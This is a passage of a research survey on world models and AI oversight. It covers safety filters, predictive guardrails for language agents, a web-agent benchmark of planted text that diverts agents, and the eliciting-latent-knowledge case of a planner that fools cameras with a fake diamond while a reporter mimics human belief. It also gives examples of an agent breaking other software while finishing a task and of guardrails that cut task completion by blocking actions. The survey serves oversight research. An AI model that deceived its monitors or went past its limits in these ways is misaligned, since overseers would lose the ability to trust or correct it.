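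In reinforcement learning, designers can build the check into the agent. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a world model based on DreamerV3 that predicts a cost as well as a reward. The cost is above zero when, for example, the robot hits something. A cost critic estimates the costs beyond the end of the rollout. The agent has to maximize its reward while keeping its total cost below a limit.

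One version of SafeDreamer plans before each action, using a variant of the cross-entropy method. Suppose the cost limit is 1 and the model predicts these results for three plans:

| Plan | Predicted reward | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the crowd | 10 | 4 |
| Around the edge | 8 | 0.5 |
| Wait, then go | 6 | 0 |

The planner discards the first plan and gives top rank to the second, which has the highest reward of the plans under the limit. If too few plans meet the limit, it ranks plans by cost alone, lowest first.

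Another version learns a safe policy in imagination and acts without planning. Its training maximises a combined score that is, in simplified form,

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

where λ is a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the limit. With λ = 0.1, going through the crowd scores 10 − 0.3 = 9.7 and going around scores 8 + 0.05 = 8.05, so the agent would still learn the dangerous route. With λ = 2, the scores are 4 and 9.

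On five simulated navigation tasks with camera input, the trained version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based agent, with 94.3% less cost. The planning version did better among moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movements as it went. But looking ahead wasn't enough by itself, since a planner that used the true simulator still struggled there. That planner looked only a short distance ahead and had no cost critic. Huang and colleagues also found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on the reconstruction loss, so safety, too, depends heavily on what the latent state keeps.

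### Safety filters in latent space

A safety filter is a separate component that monitors any policy and takes control only when necessary. Traditional filters need equations for the robot and a formula for failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) extends the idea to failures that are easy to see but hard to define mathematically, such as spilling the contents of a bag. A world model learns from recordings of safe and unsafe behaviour, and a classifier learns which latent states are failures.

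As *AnySafe* (2025) explains, the filter has two parts. A value function measures how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid, and a fallback policy steers away from failure. In its basic form, the value function satisfies

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) )

where ℓ(z) is positive if latent state z is safe and negative if it is a failure, and z′ is the state the world model predicts after action a. Suppose the bag is still upright, so ℓ is 0.5, but the robot is swinging it so fast that even the best action leads to a state with V = −0.2. Then V is already −0.2, although nothing has spilled. The filter therefore has to step in earlier, when an action would bring V close to zero. *AnySafe* also lets a user specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is running, instead of retraining the filter.

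Such a filter can miss dangers that are absent from the world model's training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose training data never showed it entering a dangerous area. The model can then wrongly predict that entering is harmless, and the filter lets the robot in. The paper proposes a filter that avoids both known failures and situations in which the model is very uncertain.

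The encoder also limits the filter. If it gives "clean" and "scraped" the same latent state, the filter has to treat both as safe or both as dangerous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much unnecessary caution this causes. It compares three designs. One uses safety labels to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, another uses them to train the world model itself, and the third uses them to train a separate encoder beside it. The paper also warns that a guarantee about latent states doesn't automatically hold for the real robot.

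### Guardrails for language agents

A guardrail for a language agent can make its predictions in words. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project running. The project works, but other programs that depended on the old version break. A check that considers only the current step would probably allow the change.

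SafePred gives a language model a text version of the current screen, the task, the proposed action, recent steps and a list of safety rules. The model predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It doesn't generate a long rollout, because errors would build up. It then lists the rules the action would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its action and plan.

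Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model, and compared it with HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against rules without predicting their results. OS-Harm consists of tasks on a desktop computer, and WASP tests whether planted text can divert a web agent. The table gives percentages of tasks:

| | Followed the rules, OS-Harm | Completed, OS-Harm | Followed the rules, WASP | Completed, WASP |
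|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred made the agent safer and more successful, but almost doubled the tokens it used. The evidence about delayed harm, which was the reason for using prediction, is much more limited and comes from 44 OS-Harm tasks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, a difference of three tasks. The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but its other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 (25%), compared with 10 without a guardrail.

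A guardrail's predictor can go wrong by accident, but *Towards Safe World Models* also covers work on misleading predictors deliberately.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a predictor with no goals of its own that explains the world and answers questions about it but doesn't act. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm. The guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high.

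The estimate should take into account every theory that fits the data. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and they put the chance of harm at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The overall estimate is

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.023

or 2.3%. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would block the action, although the most likely theory considers it almost harmless. A predictor that relied on its single best theory would have allowed it.

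The argument for this design is that a guardrail with its own goals might let a harmful action through to serve them. A system trained only to predict would have less reason to do so, if training really produces a system without goals. But even an honest system could be inaccurate, because the right theory may not be among those it considers. Someone also still has to define harm, and many small actions could add up to a disaster while each stays below the limit. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be.

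### Do the predictions make agents safer?

SafePred's results show that an agent improved with a guardrail, but not that the predictions caused the improvement. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this more directly by comparing three arrangements:

- No prediction: the agent acts without help from a world model.
- Optional advice: the agent can ask for a prediction about an action and is free to ignore it.
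- Binding check: a program checks proposed actions and blocks those with too high a predicted risk, and the agent has to revise them.

They used two environments, HarnessAudit, which consists of office work with rules about access and private information, and IS-Bench, which consists of simulated household tasks. In the main experiments, the same language model served as both agent and world model. The table gives scores out of 100 for the office work:

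| Model | Rule adherence, no prediction | Optional advice | Binding check | Task completion, no prediction | Optional advice | Binding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

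Binding checks raised rule adherence for all four models. GPT-5.6-Terra's adherence rose by 5.78 points, but its task completion fell by 4.66 points. Optional advice made adherence slightly worse for two models. Small differences may be due to chance, since three runs of Qwen3.5-27B without predictions scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8.

Binding checks raised the share of household tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%. The share fell from 28% to 21% for GLM and by less than two points for the other two models. These figures are also noisy. GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22% when advice was available, although it never requested any.

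Binding checks also increased token use, on average to 6.3 times the amount used without predictions for an office task and 3.2 times for a household task. SafePred's agent had succeeded more often with its guardrail, perhaps because GPT-4o completed few desktop tasks alone and received guidance from a newer model. For Qwen3.5-27B, the trade-off remained when either of two other models was the predictor. Binding checks still raised adherence by three or four points and lowered completion by one to three.

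Zhao and colleagues then tested the predictions separately on recorded sessions. Predictors with high accuracy were often poor at detecting danger. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses every risk. Several of the seven predictors detected a much smaller share of risky actions when tested beyond the current action, up to five actions ahead in the office work and two in the household tasks. The decline wasn't steady for every model, and Qwen-AgentWorld's detection rate fell comparatively little. The test is demanding because the predictor must also anticipate what the agent will do next.

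Even a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. In one simulated household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and returned a warning to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't support switching that strip off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the check allowed it.

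In the last experiment, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions. In the office work, Qwen3.5-27B's adherence was 85.1 with normal binding checks. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, adherence rose to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. When they reversed the predictions, so that the check blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky, adherence rose to 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that does so little has few chances to break a rule.

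Some of the gain in a safety score can therefore come from blocking actions, so a better score doesn't prove that the agent benefited from foresight. The experiment doesn't rule out that the predictions were useful. Four of the five kinds of corruption changed only the feedback to the agent and kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so the check could still block the right actions. Qwen3.5-27B also completed fewer tasks when the feedback was corrupted, which suggests that good explanations helped it find an acceptable way to finish. Gemini's adherence fell under three of these corruptions, so the content of the feedback seems to have mattered more for that model. To isolate the value of prediction, researchers could compare each guardrail with one that blocks the same share of actions at random.

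## Does a displayed prediction show what the agent knows and will do?

An overseer who watches a decoded rollout learns something about the agent only if the picture is connected to the agent's next action. That connection depends on four premises:

- The agent chooses its actions by means of the world model.
- The latent state contains the facts that matter.
- The decoder shows those facts correctly.
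- The person watching understands the picture.

A displayed prediction is faithful if it matches the information the agent uses to choose its actions. If each of the four premises held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66% of cases. Evidence for the last premise is mixed. Pictures from a world model helped participants in Singh and colleagues' study diagnose failures, but people reviewing written plans still approved many unsafe actions. Whether the other three premises hold depends on how engineers build the agent.

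### Does the prediction cause the choice?

A planner such as PlaNet chooses actions based on its rollouts. A delivery robot might pass a parked van on the left because its model predicts a collision on the right. An engineer could confirm this by removing the predicted collision and checking that the robot now goes right. The test is worth running because Zhao and colleagues' guardrail for language agents raised rule adherence even when they reversed its predictions.

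DreamerV3 would fail this test because it acts without a rollout, so editing one on the overseer's screen wouldn't change its next move. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a drone-racing agent, based on DreamerV3, that never uses its dynamics predictor in flight, because new observations are always available. A rollout that an overseer generates separately only forecasts the agent's behaviour.

A forecast can be accurate enough to prevent an accident, but when it is wrong, the overseer learns less from it than from a planner's rollout. If a planner's model wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will step back, the robot drives on because of that error, and the overseer can see the false assumption in the rollout. If DreamerV3's model makes the same mistake, the rollout shows the robot driving on, but the actor responds to the real pedestrian and might brake.

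Even a planner's rollout can leave out much of the reason for a choice. TD-MPC2's value estimate, which determines most of its choices, can't be shown as a picture. PlaNet replans after every action, so it may never carry out most of the displayed plan. Making the agent stick to that plan would solve this problem, but the agent could no longer correct its predictions along the way.

### What is the rollout a model of?

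Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three things that a world model can predict:

- A model of the environment predicts observations for any sequence of actions. In Pong, it answers the question of where the ball will be if the paddle moves up.
- A model of the agent predicts actions for any sequence of observations, such as what the player will do if the ball comes in low.
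- A joint model predicts how the agent and the environment will continue together, or how this particular match will go.

A planner's candidate rollouts come from a model of the environment. The forecast for a DreamerV3 agent is a joint prediction that combines the actor with a model of the environment. An overseer needs the joint prediction to find out whether a robot is about to hit someone, and the environment model to find out whether braking would help.

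A model can be good at one of these tasks and useless for another. Baltieri and colleagues give an example with a hidden value, 0 or 1. One action replaces the value with the result of a new coin toss, another keeps it, and after each action the agent gets a reading that is sometimes wrong. If readings are right 80% of the time and keep showing 1, the probability that the value is 1 rises from 0.8 to 0.94, 0.985, 0.996 and keeps rising. A complete model of this environment needs infinitely many states, because the agent could keep the value for any number of steps. But if the controller never keeps the value more than twice in a row, a joint model of the controller and environment needs only five states.

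A compact model learned from an agent's own behaviour may therefore cover only that behaviour. In Baltieri and colleagues' formal version, the model returns a failure symbol when given an action the agent would never take. A neural network would usually return a plausible picture instead. This matters for oversight because an overseer who considers stopping the robot needs a prediction for an action the robot might never have chosen. The proof concerns ideal models, but it fits Lu and colleagues' Pong models, whose faults became obvious only when an outside controller played in them.

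### How a decoder can omit or invent a detail

An overseer can miss a fact because the latent state doesn't contain it or because the decoder doesn't show it. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) froze the joint-embedding model LeWAM and then trained a decoder for it. In a task with a T-shaped block, the decoded frames showed the block in the right place but blurred its rotation. Objects that the researchers had added as distractions almost disappeared from the predicted frames. Ignoring them is sensible for an agent that only has to push the block, but an overseer would need to see them if one were, for example, a cup of hot coffee.

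In a lifting task, the decoder showed some distracting blocks in the wrong place, which the paper attributes to the decoder rather than the model. *LePlanner* (2026) explains when it is possible to tell which of the two caused an error. For a simple task with two rooms, its decoder reproduced unseen frames with a typical error of about half a brightness level out of 255, so mistakes in the decoded rollouts probably come from the world model, unless a rollout has reached latent states unlike those in the decoder's training. For the block-pushing task, the decoder was only 3.7 times better than always showing the average frame. Its images were accurate enough to locate the block, but a blur in them could not be treated as evidence about the model.

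Invented details are more dangerous than blurred ones because they look normal. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with Dreamer 4's general design on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of error:

- Given a maze it had never seen, the model could show the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. This happened before it had predicted a single step.
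- Some rollouts looked plausible but hardly depended on the action. An overseer would then see much the same future for "brake" and "accelerate".
- Some long rollouts contained impossible events. In Pong, the ball could jump back into play when somebody scored, so a viewer might not notice that the agent had lost the point.

The picture of the maze doesn't show the overseer which part of the system is wrong. If the latent state still contains the true walls, the agent may steer correctly while the screen shows a false maze. If the encoder has lost them, the picture accurately shows the false information the agent will act on. Decisive details can also change during a rollout. IRIS turned enemies into rewards in Asterix, and Alonso and colleagues also saw it change the bricks and the score between frames in Breakout.

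Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels. One decodes a predicted latent state, ẑ, encodes the resulting picture again and measures the difference:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

The other two signals measure how much a prediction changes while the model removes noise from it, and how much predictions differ when they start from different noise. On about 9,000 unseen sequences, all three signals tended to be higher where the rollout was less accurate. High values are useful warnings, but low values don't guarantee that a picture is accurate. For example, if the encoder has replaced a new maze with a familiar one, decoding and encoding again could return the same latent state and a low u, even though the picture shows the wrong maze.

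*MEND* (2026) looks for errors in the latent state and uses the decoder only for inspection. It counts a prediction as a hallucination if the environment couldn't reach the predicted state from the current one, or could reach it only through a different action. Predicting that a car speeds up after braking would be an error of the second kind.

Engineers can also train the decoder to output particular facts. SkyDreamer's decoder learned to output information that was available in training but isn't in the drone's raw observations. This makes the latent state more likely to keep that information, and it lets engineers find errors in the drone's estimate of its own state without another flight. As with Maes and colleagues' probes, someone has to choose the facts in advance.

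### The guarded diamond

A perfectly accurate picture can still mislead the person who sees it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor uses a camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a planner searches for actions that lead to such videos.

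Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old image. The predicted video would then show a diamond on its pedestal, and it would accurately predict what the camera records. More cameras would help, but a capable planner might fool those too.

To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have represented in some form that the camera would stop showing the real room. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues propose training a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would supply the correct answers for situations they understand.

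Two very different reporters could result. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Situation | Video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
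|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera clumsily | A photograph of a diamond | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

Ordinary training data contain only situations like the first three, because people can't label the fourth correctly. Both reporters get every training example right, so they have the same loss and nothing in training favors the honest one. If people label some perfect fakes anyway, they will say the diamond is there, and the human simulator will fit the data better than the honest reporter.

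### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case where that method produces a dishonest reporter.

One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who considers only three others concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copied this observer would make mistakes in training. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough person, who checks all hundred flaws, would still fit the data. It would fail when the AI system used a physical effect in the camera's transistors that no person knew about.

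Another remedy uses AI assistants to teach people about such effects, so that they can label more situations. This could fail because training a network may take fewer resources than gaining the same knowledge through anything resembling science. A future network might predict how proteins fold when no one has the resources to build a second system that explains why. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that the available resources can produce, and still miss what only the predictor has learned.

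People could also adopt the best predictive model a computer search can find, even one they would never have thought of. But that model might have no concept of a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to predict the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is there. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes translating between an AI system's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that would favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data equally well, and argue that these are insufficient too.

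These counterexamples show that a remedy can fail, not that it usually will. In practice, a direct translator might be the simplest thing for a network to learn. Christiano and colleagues require a remedy to work even in the worst case because a method that works only while people can follow the AI system's plans could fail with little warning soon after the system becomes more capable than people.

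Kadavath and colleagues (2022), cited in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. Burns and colleagues (2022) found, without using labels, directions in a language model's internal activity that track whether a statement is true. A direction that tracks the truth in familiar cases might instead track what people believe in unfamiliar ones. Researchers can test for this by hiding facts from the people who label the data, but these tests cover only the tricks that researchers can think of.

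*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling a language model, during training, how good the oversight behind each judgement was. In use, it has to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The model must therefore extrapolate beyond the best oversight in its training data. It might extrapolate to an evaluator who has all the facts, or only to a very attentive person who still relies on the video. The method doesn't guarantee which, so the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues described remains.

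### Reading a plan directly from the network

If a decoder or a reporter can mislead, researchers can try to examine the computation that produces the agent's actions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. The agent has no explicit world model, only a three-layer recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before each move.

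Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's internal activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen. They did far better than similar probes that received only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some routes had gaps.

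The routes often grew forward from a box and backward from a target at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced one that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved. The plans became readable at around the point in training when extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles.

To find out whether the plans caused the behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed levels with a short route and a longer one, then added numbers to the network that stood for "never" along the short route and for the first move of the long one. The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent then solved the level by the long route:

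| Change to the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, numbers from the probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random numbers | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, numbers from the probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the plans. It gives an overseer more evidence about what causes the agent's actions than a DreamerV3 rollout does, even though DreamerV3 has a world model and the Sokoban agent has none. In Baltieri and colleagues' terms, the plan is closer to a joint prediction than to a model of the environment, because it describes what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. It doesn't show what would happen if someone made the agent do something else.

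Sokoban also suits this method unusually well, because each square of the board corresponds to one position in the network and Bush and colleagues could guess which concepts a plan would need. There is no obvious list of concepts to look for in the case of a delivery robot in a street. The researchers found similar evidence in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

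### Readable information and used information

Similar methods work on explicit world models. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on IRIS and DIAMOND and measured accuracy with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. In Breakout, which has many bricks, the best scores for the ball's height were only 0.58 and 0.57. An overseer who relied on these probes would often see the ball in the wrong place.

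Zhang also altered IRIS's internal numbers along the directions the probes had found in Breakout. Larger alterations changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. This suggests the model uses the information, but large alterations in almost any direction might disturb the predictions. The test also did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the matching place.

Other studies also distinguish information that a probe can read from information that the network uses. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) focuses on changes to a recurrent world model's latent state that can start and sustain a different rollout. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) concludes from earlier work that physical information in such models is readable and "sometimes functionally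 used".

Changing the rollout by editing information in the latent state doesn't show that the agent's choice depends on that information. A probe might find a pedestrian's position in a robot's latent state, and editing it might move the pedestrian in the predicted video, even though the policy ignores pedestrians. To rule this out, researchers would have to edit the position in the latent state and check whether the robot steers differently.

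### A world model recovered from behaviour

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that some agents reveal a model of their environment through their actions alone, so nobody has to look inside the network. The method is to give the agent carefully chosen goals and record its first action for each one.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to know how likely a lock is to open when a robot turns the key. The robot can meet its goal either by raising its left arm and then having the lock open at most k times in ten tries, or by raising its right arm and then having the lock open more than k times. If the true probability is 0.7, the robot's best choice is the right arm when k = 6, which succeeds 65% of the time, and the left arm when k = 7, which succeeds 62% of the time. The engineer can infer from this switch between k = 6 and k = 7 that the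 probability is about 0.6 to 0.7.

More precisely, let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Let n be the largest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

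With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.9, the estimate is within 0.045 of the true probability. The more reliable the agent is, or the longer the goals it can pursue, the more accurate its model must be. This does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

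The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent observes the states fully and acts deterministically. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the assumption about δ. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

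Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use a recovered model to check an agent's plans, and that the model would be most accurate for the most capable agents. This would help proposals such as guaranteed safe AI, which need a good world model. But the guarantee on the recovered model's accuracy is weak for rare events. For an accident with a probability of 0.001, the same n and δ allow an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Reducing the allowed error to a tenth of the probability would require an agent that can handle goals with about 220,000 steps.

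The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. Within the error bound, the method recovers the environment's true behaviour, not the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong in exactly the case an overseer cares about. Richens and colleagues can recover those beliefs, but only by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to them. The recovered model doesn't show what the agent wants either, because the person asking has to supply the goals. Those goals have to refer to states that the person can already describe, so the person can't ask about a fake diamond without a way to specify one.

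*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe the full state. The goals in this version still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, such as keeping a diamond visible on camera, the guarantee no longer holds, and Cifuentes points out that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.
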